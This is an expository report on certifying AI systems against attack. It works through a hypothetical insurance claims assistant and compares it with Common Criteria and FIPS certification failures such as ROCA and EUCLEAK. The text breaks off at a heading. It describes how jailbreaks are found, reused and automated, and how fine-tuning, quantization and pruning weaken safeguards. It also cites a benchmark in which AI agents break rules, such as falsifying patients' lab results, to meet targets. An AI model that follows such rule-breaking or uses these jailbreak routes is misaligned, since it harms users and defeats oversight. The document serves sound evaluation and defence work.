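Testers with more access can find successful attacks faster. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the defences and versions of the model with some protections removed, and let it see the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some defences so that the testers could attack the others separately. Outsiders lack these advantages, so they would probably need more than the few hours reported, but they can keep trying for months after a laboratory's contract has ended.

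Finding an attack can also take much more effort than reusing it. Suppose a fraudster spends 30 hours finding an invoice that the claims assistant will pay. If he publishes it, the next fraudster needs only a few minutes. AISI's 10-minute result came from a public weakness, and in the competition on AI agents, attacks on one model often worked on others. A measured effort of 30 hours therefore applies only to the first attacker, and only until someone shares the method or the supplier blocks it.

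Automation lowers the cost of attacks even if nobody shares anything. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI models can also attack ordinary computer networks more cheaply than before. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take over a well-protected simulated network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error helped the models. Still, a certifier who had used GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker would have recorded no successful takeovers of a network that a later model did take over.

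### Writing the result into a certificate

The claims assistant's certificate could report a trial like this: "In March 2027, forty paid testers spent 600 hours attacking version 3.2 by email. Ten of them had broken similar systems before. They could use automated tools, knew how the filters worked and saw every reply. Success meant any false payment or any disclosure of another customer's record. The testers obtained two records but no payments." A reader can compare these attackers with the ones she fears and see that the assistant failed to protect customers' records.

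The certificate should also state the cost of the trial. If the 600 hours cost €60,000, the insurer learns that €60,000 spent searching for attacks failed to produce a false payment, although a fraudster might still find a working attack on his first day.

The certifier should repeat the trial early if someone publishes an attack on the same underlying model, or if a new automated tool can do the testers' work for a tenth of the price.

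## The record of products already certified as secure

Certificates for AI systems are too new to show how often attackers defeat certified systems. Common Criteria, which covers a wide range of products, and FIPS 140, the American standard for encryption hardware and software, have a much longer record. Both schemes have certified products with serious flaws, but the published figures do not give a reliable failure rate.

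### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor writes a security target, a document that defines the target of evaluation and lists its security claims. Vendors usually base the claims on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product. The evaluation laboratory sets up the product following the vendor's instructions, tests the claims and looks for vulnerabilities. According to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), this takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The national body that grants the certificate publishes the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's technical report.

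Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, and a plus sign marks additional requirements. A higher level means the laboratory saw more evidence and examined it more closely, not that the product has stronger defences. A separate scale shows how capable an attacker the laboratory assumed when it searched for vulnerabilities. The American scheme has dropped the EALs and tests every product of one kind against the same protection profile.

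Patel evaluated network and server products at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. He explains that in American-style evaluations, the search for vulnerabilities is narrower than buyers imagine. The laboratory searches public sources for known flaws and tries those that might apply, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. If the vendor has not said that the product contains an outdated software library, the laboratory cannot look up that library's flaws. The method has no step for finding unknown flaws, so finding one depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

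Most of an evaluator's other work consists of negative tests, such as sending the product wrong passwords and oversized packets to check that it refuses them. Patel points out that refusals are hard to judge and to document. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording of the traffic shows that the connection closed, but not why. Evaluators can stage some failures, such as a breakdown in the source of random numbers, only on a modified version of the product. They also test one requirement at a time and can miss flaws that appear when two functions interact. The certificate does not show how thoroughly each claim was tested.

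### Matching certificates with published vulnerabilities

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws that gives the vendor, name and version of each affected product. A program matched a certificate to a listed product if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates and judged 89% of them correct.

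Researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, about 7% of those they examined. Only 684 certificates matched any product in the vulnerability database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. Neither figure is a failure rate. The first includes certificates that matched no product in the database, and the second is probably too high because the database is more likely to list a product if someone has found a flaw in it.

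Of the vulnerabilities that matched, 59% became public after the certificate was issued. The other 41% were already public, but laboratories may not have overlooked them, since the certified version may have included a patch. The most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software. The largest group was buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for its data.

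Janovsky and colleagues also found that products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but about as many of them. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if higher levels go with fewer or milder vulnerabilities. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.02 with the number of vulnerabilities, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.28 with their average severity. Six of the nine individual requirements they examined, including independent testing and vulnerability analysis, had correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35.

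There are reasons for caution about both results. Average severity can be calculated only for products with a known vulnerability, so that correlation is based on a small minority of certificates. The correlation with the number of vulnerabilities includes thousands of certificates that matched nothing in the database and were counted as having none.

The analysis also leaves out smart cards, because their makers rarely report flaws to the database. The database had only two distinct vulnerabilities for smart cards, affecting 23 certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that smart cards hold 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above. The analysis therefore omits most of the products that received the closest scrutiny.

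A vulnerability may also lie outside the target of evaluation. The certification report for one network camera stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network interface. The study would still count a flaw there against the certificate, which is unfair to the laboratory but probably matches what buyers of a certified camera expect.

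### Who looks for flaws, and where

The study compares certified products only with each other, so it cannot show whether certification makes a product more secure. Comparing them with uncertified products would also be difficult. Governments and banks buy certified products to protect valuable secrets, which makes those products attractive targets for criminals and for researchers who want to publish an important result. More people looking for flaws will find more of them, even if the products are better than their uncertified rivals. Another bias would favor certified products, because a vendor with a capable security team is more likely to seek a demanding certificate and would probably have made a better product anyway.

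The number of published flaws also depends on how open the vendor is. In the data of Janovsky and colleagues, a requirement concerning procedures for handling reported flaws correlated slightly positively with the number of vulnerabilities (0.06), perhaps because vendors with such procedures publish more of the flaws they learn about. The researchers tested only for negative correlations and did not pursue this result.

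### Three flaws that evaluators missed

**ROCA (2017).** An RSA key, used to sign or decrypt data, depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who works out the primes from the public part of the key can impersonate its owner. A software library from the chip maker Infineon chose primes with a structure that made this feasible. *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research centre that helped discover the flaw, estimates that working out the primes costs $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

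By 2012, the library was in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. Researchers found the flaw about five years later, in January 2017, and had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys when they announced it. Their paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards and passports.

Every RSA key that the vulnerable library generated had the flaw, so a laboratory did not need a larger test to encounter it. Any key it generated on one of these chips would have been an example. The keys worked normally, and the laboratories evidently did not check for this structure. The discoverers found it by analysing the statistics of a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart. In a talk in Estonia, Ansper (2017) asked how the flaw could have got through certification, and answered that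 certificates do not guarantee security against known and unknown threats.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is meant to protect a computer's keys even from someone who controls its operating system. One TPM from STMicroelectronics produced digital signatures slightly faster when a secret number used in the calculation began with zeros. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed about 40,000 signatures over 80 minutes and used the timings to calculate its secret signing key.

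The module had FIPS 140-2 level 2 and Common Criteria EAL4+ certificates. Its protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks, so the flaw was within the scope of the evaluation. One of the affected certificates dates from 2018, and Moghimi and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2019. They do not say how many of these modules were in use, but estimate that hundreds of thousands of computers had the types of TPM they attacked.

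The researchers also attacked Intel's software-based TPM, which they contrast with certified hardware. With the same level of access, they needed only about 1,250 signatures and four minutes to recover its key. The certified module was harder to break, but comparing two products is weak evidence that certification was the reason.

**EUCLEAK (2024).** In another Infineon library, one step in producing a signature varied in how long it took. An attacker who has the device for a few minutes can measure its electromagnetic emissions, extract the key and copy the device. Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. NinjaLab believes that every Infineon security chip that uses the library has the flaw, but does not say how many devices that affects. Electronic passports also contain the chips, though NinjaLab had not tested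 the attack on any. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German authorities found that the country's identity card was not vulnerable.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. These evaluations used the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, according to a passage apparently from Roche's paper, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024). If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2%. Either the flaw was extremely hard for the laboratories to find, or the evaluations largely repeated one another. Repetition is plausible because the evaluations covered the same library, and *Chain of trust* notes that evaluators can reuse parts of earlier ones.

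Moghimi and colleagues, an outside team, also came close to finding the flaw in 2019. They noticed that signing times on an Infineon TPM varied, but they tried several ways to exploit this and none worked. If NinjaLab is right that every existing version of Infineon's TPMs is affected, the chip Moghimi's team tested was vulnerable despite their negative result.

### The laboratory's customer

In all three cases, the vendor had chosen and paid the laboratory, as is normal under both schemes. Janovsky and colleagues conclude that this conflict of interest, together with confidential testing methods, undermines the credibility of certification. They compared assurance requirements rather than laboratories, so their statistics do not show how many flaws the conflict caused. A well-paid, independent laboratory could also have missed EUCLEAK.

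Such a laboratory would have found it harder to miss the flaw in the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card's PIN. The protection profile for these terminals required them to detect a device added to record PINs, or to respond in a way that kept the PIN safe. Murdoch and colleagues showed that a criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried card details and PINs unencrypted. The terminal had a rear compartment large enough to hide the recording device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

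Vendors advertised the i3300 terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. When Murdoch and colleagues asked for the certification report and the name of the laboratory, they got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work. The British banks' trade association ran its own scheme and called such products "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Patel's paper describes the terminal as certified, so even a former evaluator can overlook the distinction.

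The case shows that an evaluation may be worth little when nobody checks the laboratory. It is less clear how much the official check adds, because national bodies certified the Infineon and STMicroelectronics chips and also missed the flaws.

Vendors can also get an easier evaluation without a lenient laboratory. Patel describes consultants who look for the smallest set of claims a laboratory can evaluate, and vendors who keep functions such as password checking out of the evaluation by assigning them to another system. An accurate certificate can therefore leave out the functions that customers use most.

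### Flaws fixed before certification

The public record is biased against certification because failures make the news and successes are usually confidential. Patel gives typical examples of what evaluators catch. A vendor claims that its device supports twelve encryption methods, but the evaluator finds only nine. Another device accepts an outdated protocol that it is supposed to reject, or a digital certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken. A search for known flaws also reliably finds old vulnerabilities in software libraries, if the vendor has disclosed which libraries it used.

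When an evaluation finds a fault, the vendor may correct the device or amend the security target to remove the false claim. Amending the target makes the certificate more accurate but does not improve the product. Patel does not estimate how often either happens, and laboratories owe their clients confidentiality, so the number of flaws that evaluation removes is unknown.

A certified product with a flaw may also be better than no product. The EUCLEAK attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill, whereas criminals can steal passwords remotely with fake websites. NinjaLab therefore advises that using an affected YubiKey is still safer than using no such device.

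Certification may work better in some industries than in others. The National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) records a panelist's complaint about a rating under the Orange Book, the predecessor of Common Criteria: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Other participants suggested studying successes too, and pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration's long experience of certifying software. Aviation is only a partial model for security, because most of the hazards it deals with are accidents rather than attacks.

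### What carries over to AI

Shared parts are a concern for AI as well. Eighty evaluations of products with the same Infineon library were not eighty independent checks of that library. If a dozen insurers bought claims assistants built on the same language model, and a dozen laboratories tried the same published attacks on them, the twelve certificates would provide little more assurance than one. Later laboratories would add more assurance if they had to try methods earlier ones had not used.

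A laboratory that generated a key with the ROCA flaw had evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it. A laboratory testing the claims assistant could likewise fail to recognise a customer's record that the assistant had disguised in code. If the laboratory kept the assistant's replies, it could re-examine them after learning what to look for.

Common Criteria's testing method is harder to transfer to AI systems. An evaluator can check a list of encryption methods one by one, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. Patel considers it an open question what a security requirement for a machine-learning component should state and how a laboratory would test it.

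How long flaws stayed hidden in certified chips is also a poor guide to how long they will stay hidden in AI systems. ROCA went undetected for about five years and EUCLEAK for about 14, but AISI's experts have broken the safeguards of well-defended language models within hours. The certifier of a language model can usually assume that some jailbreak will work, whereas a chip certifier worries mainly about a flaw that nobody knows about.

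Certificates for AI systems will also need to be linked to later incidents, which Common Criteria does badly. In June 2017 an Austrian company's memo naming two products affected by the ROCA flaw went to all EU governments. The Estonian government did not learn until September, shortly before local elections with online voting, that its identity cards were also vulnerable. The cards used a different certified chip with the same flawed library. Searching Common Criteria's website for the library's name found only three certificates, while Janovsky and colleagues' tool linked 16 directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

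The study recommends that every certificate have a unique identifier and a standard, machine-readable description of the product, and that certifiers publish the reason when a certificate ends. Buyers often cannot tell why a certificate ended. The study found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two of those products had a known vulnerability, so most of the early endings probably had other causes. In response to EUCLEAK, the German certification body issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software, but it told heise online that manufacturers using the affected parts inform their own customers if necessary.

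The claims assistant's certificate should name the underlying model and its exact version, the filters, and any outside software the assistant uses. When someone publishes an attack on that model, the certifier could then search for every certificate that depends on it and notify the insurers the same day.

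## Before-and-after evidence on updating a certified system

After the certifier tells the insurers about a published attack, the supplier will probably repair the claims assistant within days. But the certificate covers only the flawed version. How much this matters depends on what else the repair changes, which researchers can measure by attacking the model before and after an update.

### Patched and no longer certified

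People who use FIPS 140 encryption modules often ask NIST whether a security patch cancels a module's certificate. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, revised August 2026) explains that the original version keeps its validation, but the patched version has none because nobody has tested the changed code. NIST still strongly recommends patching first. The vendor should then quickly have a laboratory test the new version, and a faster procedure exists for patches that fix a published vulnerability. NIST leaves the decision to each organisation because it lacks the information and the authority to make it.

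FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, faces the same conflict. Agencies must use validated encryption and install security updates, but sometimes they cannot do both. In its policy on cryptographic modules, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers a patched module without validation to a validated one with known flaws, partly because patches often leave the tested encryption functions unchanged. The older module may still be the better choice if the provider has already blocked the flaw another way. Providers that install patches early must be able to show that each new major version was submitted for validation within six months of its release.

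Validation can take a long time. In July 2026 FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review for the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, and another 234 still in laboratories. All certificates under the previous version were due to become "historical" on 21 September 2026, so a module could lose its status even if neither its code nor the known attacks on it had changed. A provider still waiting for its new certificate could keep the old module or switch early to the unvalidated one. FedRAMP said it could not and would not help providers decide, and they had to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

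Medical device makers have more freedom. They can patch a device at any time, and the FDA does not usually review changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, though the maker is responsible for validating the changed software. According to the trade publication Healthcare Packaging, security updates that could harm patients do not count as routine. Since the FDA does not test devices itself, the maker may be the only party that has tested a device after a routine patch.

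Algorithm testing is one part of FIPS validation that is easy to repeat. An encryption algorithm has a known correct output for every input, so once a vendor has set up the connection, NIST's server can automatically check the algorithms in each new release. These are positive tests. The supplier of the claims assistant can also automate a collection of old attacks, but if the updated assistant resists them all, that does not show that the update has created no new weakness.

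### Changes made for other reasons

Many updates are made for reasons unrelated to security. For example, a supplier might fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. As *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recounts, ten harmful examples were enough to compromise a GPT model for less than $0.20.

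Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless examples can weaken safeguards. This result is more troubling for a certifier, because a supplier that trains on harmless data has no reason to suspect that it is changing the system's security. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes later evidence that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safeguards the most, and ordinary business data such as an insurer's itemised repair bills contains many lists.

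In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), researchers write harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, train the model to answer them, and examine when it also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones. The supplier would be making a similar change if it trained the claims assistant to accept honest claims about stolen cars that the assistant had kept rejecting.

Suppliers also compress models by storing their learned numbers less precisely, so that they run on cheaper hardware. They often check afterwards that the answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this check is enough to show that a model is still safe, using 45 compressed versions of six small models. In nine versions, the quality score stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 points.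 In one compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8 points and the refusal rate fell by 68.

Seven of the nine cases came from two compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which had produced only 11 of the 45 versions. Formats that kept more precision changed the refusal rate by less than three points. Kadadekar used automated judges, though a second judge confirmed all nine cases, and tested no model with more than about seven billion parameters. Larger models may be less affected. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that compression changed the success rate of attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by only 0.7 and 2.0 points on two test sets, and that the seven-billion-parameter model fared worse.

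*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews mixed findings on compression, including one study that found compressed models more resistant to attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly. A laboratory that tested only the first kind of attack would have recorded an improvement.

In a small study, a chance difference can also look like an effect. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, and three compressed versions of it on 300 harmful requests. The original complied with 14.7% of them, and the compressed versions with 13.3%, 11.0% and 19.0%. The rise to 19.0% is 13 more requests. If the original and that compressed version had been tested on separate samples of requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Since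 both were tested on the same requests, counting how many answers changed from refusal to compliance, and how many changed the other way, would be more informative than comparing totals.

The judge can also cause errors. When Agnihotri and colleagues compressed an even smaller model in the harshest format, its recorded compliance rose from 57% to 78%. But a check for repeated phrases flagged 42% of its answers as incoherent, up from 3% before compression, so some of the recorded compliance may have been useless to an attacker.

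*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) does count changes request by request, in a small Llama model shrunk by pruning, which removes the learned numbers that seem to matter least. After pruning removed a tenth of the model's learned numbers, it answered 9% of harmful requests that the original had refused. After pruning removed a fifth, it answered 14%. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern for bias. Between 6% and 21% of test items that had shown no bias showed bias after severe compression, and standard quality measures did not detect the change.

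### New releases of a model

Makers usually try to improve security between releases, and often succeed. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. But some small models resisted only because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak's instructions. A more capable successor might follow them, so an upgrade can make an attack work even if it weakens no safeguard. *PandaGuard* (2025) covered a wider range of makers and found no consistent improvement over time. Qwen3 models, for example, could be less safe than the older Qwen2.5.

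The largest before-and-after comparison of recent models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used an automated attacker to make 15,652 attempts on each of three Anthropic models. Half the attempts used a search that revised its prompts based on the replies, and the other half rewrote a harmful request once in more persuasive language. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

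| Model, oldest first | Search | Persuasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 did worst overall, but Franco attacked it some months after the others and with a newer attacking model, so some of the increase may reflect a better attacker. Fable 5 did well against the search partly because it replied to only 56% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. When Franco counted only the attempts that received a reply, the success rates against the two models were almost equal.

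The search succeeded at nearly the same rate against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, but across both methods the two models' weak points barely overlapped. Attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 on technical requests, such as developing software exploits, and against Fable 5.1 on requests for help with psychological manipulation. A certifier who compared only the two search success rates would have concluded that little had changed.

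A stricter definition of a successful attack can hide such changes completely. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts only universal jailbreaks, and it found none for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Claude and GPT models. This is useful evidence that the makers kept a basic level of protection through an upgrade, but the measure would not count a single fraudulent invoice that works.

An upgrade can also change how a system behaves when nobody is attacking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 tasks in which they could reach a target only by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patients' laboratory results. The newer model broke rules more often than the older one in four of the nine model families and less often in the other five. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in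 80 runs. Since each task appeared twice with different wording, Li and colleagues treated the 80 runs as 40 independent tests, which gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the model's failure rate.

### Comparing two versions attack by attack

Suppose a laboratory tries the same 1,000 attacks on the certified claims assistant and on the updated version. Twenty attacks succeed against each version, but only five succeed against both.

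| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resisted** | 965 | 15 |
| **Old version failed** | 15 | 5 |

The update closed 15 weaknesses and opened 15 new ones, but a certifier who sees only the scores would miss this because both versions have an attack success rate of 2%. Of the 980 attacks that the certified version resisted, 1.5% succeed against the updated version. The 95% confidence interval for attacks chosen in the same way is about 0.9% to 2.5%.

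Comparing the versions attack by attack also makes a real decline in resistance easier to detect. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 15 succeed on both versions, five only on the old one and 20 only on the new one. The attack success rates are 2.0% for the old version and 3.5% for the new. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of attacks, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. But the 15 shared successes carry no information about the difference between the versions. If the update had not affected overall resistance, each of the other 25 attacks would be equally likely to succeed only on the old version or only on the new one, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 20 would occur only 0.4% of the time.

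These calculations assume that an attack gives the same result every time, which is often false for language models. Suppose the assistant has 80 weaknesses, the attack on each one succeeds one time in four, and the laboratory tests the same version twice. On average, 20 attacks will succeed in each round and only five will succeed in both, which is the pattern in the table even though the assistant has not changed.

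Variation on this scale is realistic. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt, and the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. The laboratory should therefore repeat each attack, perhaps ten times, on both versions. It should also test the old version in two separate rounds. If the results differ between those rounds as often as they differ between the old and new versions, the differences are not evidence that the update changed anything.

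Replaying only the 20 attacks that broke the old version saves money but can overstate the improvement. In the example, just five would still work, so the supplier could claim to have removed 75% of the weaknesses, but the replay would miss all 15 new ones. With the 80 unreliable attacks, the replay would show the same 75% improvement even if the system had not been updated.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses a better design. The researchers searched for attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models separately, then replayed each collection against the other generations. Old attacks that still work reveal weaknesses the newer model has kept. Attacks found on the newer model that fail on the older one may reveal weaknesses the update introduced. They ran only three searches per model, and acknowledge that their significance test for comparing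 two models could not have given a *p*-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

For the claims assistant, the certifier should ask for results from a fixed set of attacks run on both versions, and from a new search for attacks on the updated version with the same budget as the original trial. The judge and the definition of success should stay the same. If a better attack program becomes available, the laboratory should run it on both versions so that it does not mistake better attacks for a weaker assistant. The supplier should also state what the update was meant to do. If a filter meant to block one invoice attack also changes how the assistant responds to requests for customers' records, the laboratory should find out why.

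The certifier also has to choose which versions to compare. If each monthly update may let through half a percentage point more attacks than the last, the assistant could be six points worse after a year without failing any comparison. The certifier therefore needs to compare each new version with the last certified version as well as the one just before it. Comparing only the first and latest versions is also misleading. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. In three of the model families it followed, the gap widened in the middle version and then narrowed. Customers who used the middle version would have had the least secure product, which a comparison of the first and latest versions would have missed.

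Before-and-after comparison is impossible if the old version is no longer available. Car makers already have this problem. Leverett and colleagues explain that manufacturers test vehicle software in a "lab car", a rig containing all the computers of a particular car model, which costs at least $50,000. Manufacturers want to rebuild these rigs for newer models rather than keep hundreds of old ones. The supplier of the claims assistant should have to keep the certified version, including the underlying AI model, in working order until the certificate ends.

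A certifier who has kept different kinds of evidence separate may not need to retest the whole system after an update. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing the training data, the training process and the finished model's behaviour separately, and argues that certification has to continue as the model changes. If an update altered only the assistant's instructions, the evidence about the model's training would still be valid, and the laboratory could spend its whole budget on new attacks.

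### Updates that cause the damage

An update can be harmful even when the version it replaces was sound. In 2020 investigators discovered that spies had broken into the software company SolarWinds and hidden a backdoor in updates to its network management program, Orion. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's genuine digital signature. The attackers used the backdoor to break into far fewer organisations, including US government departments. Customers who delayed the updates were safer than those who installed them promptly.

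On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file for its Falcon software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. Customers could delay new versions of the program until others had tried them, but they could not delay data files. A language model's filters and instructions are similar to these data files, since a supplier can change them several times a day without changing the product's version number.

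A supplier can limit this kind of failure by sending each update to a few customers first. Such a trial might not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which could stay inactive for up to two weeks. Preventing that kind of attack depends more on how securely the supplier builds and signs its updates, so a certificate for a frequently updated product should also cover the update system.

The supplier may not control every update. If the claims assistant uses a language model that another company runs on its own servers, that company can replace the model, or serve a compressed version to save money, without changing anything on the supplier's computers. The certificate would then describe a system no longer in use. Kadadekar's results suggest that the supplier might not notice the change, because the answers could remain just as good while the model refused far fewer harmful requests.

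The supplier's contract could require the model company to keep the same version running and give notice before changing it, but the supplier would then also have to wait for security improvements. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors deal with security flaws, warns in *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* that AI systems may be hard to update if they depend on a specific version of someone else's model. Systems that cannot be updated become less secure over time as people discover new flaws and attacks. CERT/CC adds that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability in an AI system would mean.

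The supplier can also check for unannounced changes. Suppose it sends the model the same 200 harmful requests every day, and the certified version refuses about 190 of them. That number would usually vary by about three by chance. A fall of 12 percentage points, the smallest among Kadadekar's nine cases, would mean 24 fewer refusals and be obvious on the first day. A fall of two points would mean only four fewer, which would take many days of results to distinguish from chance.

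### Which changes escape a new test

Regulators could require an outside test before every update, but the queue for FIPS 140 validation shows how slow that can be. Most rules therefore exempt some changes.

| Rule | Changes that need no new outside assessment before release | Who applies the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes planned in the first assessment, and others that affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose | The maker, unless a notified body issued a certificate |
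| FDA change control plan | Changes that follow a plan the FDA has authorised | The maker |
| FDA policy on security patches | Most changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity | The maker |
| UN Regulation No. 156, vehicle software updates | Updates that do not affect functions covered by type approval | The maker, under an audited procedure |
| EU Common Criteria scheme | Patches outside the target of evaluation, and urgent repairs of critical flaws | The certificate holder, under a certified procedure |

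The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A maker that assesses its own system also decides whether a change meets this definition. It could compress the model, see that the answers were as good as before, and conclude in good faith that compliance was unaffected. Running the same attacks on both versions would give better evidence, but the definition does not mention such a test. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives some owners a reason to avoid major security redesigns, which could end the exemption.

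UN Regulation No. 156 similarly relies on the car maker, which must assess whether each update affects a type-approved function and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. The maker must also protect updates from tampering and make sure that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. Meeting these duties addresses the dangers of a hijacked or faulty update, but it does not show that the new software resists attacks.

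In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI medical device describes its planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The FDA can authorise the plan together with the device. This suits foreseeable changes, such as retraining a model each year on new scans, because the plan can set the minimum accuracy for each new version. Makers cannot describe a repair for an attack that nobody has invented, but they could require every planned release to pass a test that runs the same attacks on the old and new versions.

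The FDA's rule on security patches covers unforeseen attacks. Assuming that a small security fix won't affect the medical functions is sensible for conventional software but riskier for a language model, because training the model to refuse a new jailbreak might also make it refuse legitimate questions from doctors. US law requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws discovered after sale, along with a list of the device's software components, as 24x7 Magazine reports. The FDA (2026) reissued its guidance on device cybersecurity in February.

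The EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC) deals with the dilemma most directly. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. If it later discovers a critical vulnerability, it may release the patch at once but must send it to the laboratory within five working days for re-evaluation. The vendor only has to report a patch to the certification body if the patch is for a part of the product outside the target of evaluation. A certifier of the claims assistant would worry about that exemption if the target had left out the mailbox or the payment system.

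Certifying a patching procedure, like certifying a company's management, does not show that any particular version is secure. Under EUCC, the laboratory therefore examines urgent patches after their release.

The case for releasing a security patch before the retest is strong when attackers already know about the flaw. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch, and some British hospitals stopped accepting emergency patients. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. A fraudster can copy a published invoice attack in minutes, while an attacker would have to search for any new weakness in the patched version.

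NIST's June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's theorem presents updating as a permanent part of security. NIST recommends that red teams constantly search for new attacks, that developers continuously strengthen guardrails against the attacks they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This is advice and grants no certificate, so it does not exempt any update from testing. The announcement also does not mention checking whether strengthening a guardrail against one attack has weakened the defence against another, which the paired comparison measures.

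The insurer could combine these approaches. When someone publishes an attack on the assistant, the supplier would release a repair the same day and send the laboratory the original and repaired versions. Until the paired results arrived, the insurer would have a clerk approve every payment, so that a fraudster could not exploit a new weakness in the repaired version to get paid automatically.

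## Case reports and experiments on secure parts that form an insecure whole

If the target of evaluation is the model and its filters, a laboratory that attacks two versions of the claims assistant will still miss any weakness that appears only when the model can reach the mailbox and the payment system. Banks had a similar problem in 2001 with a device that held the highest American security rating.

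### The IBM 4758

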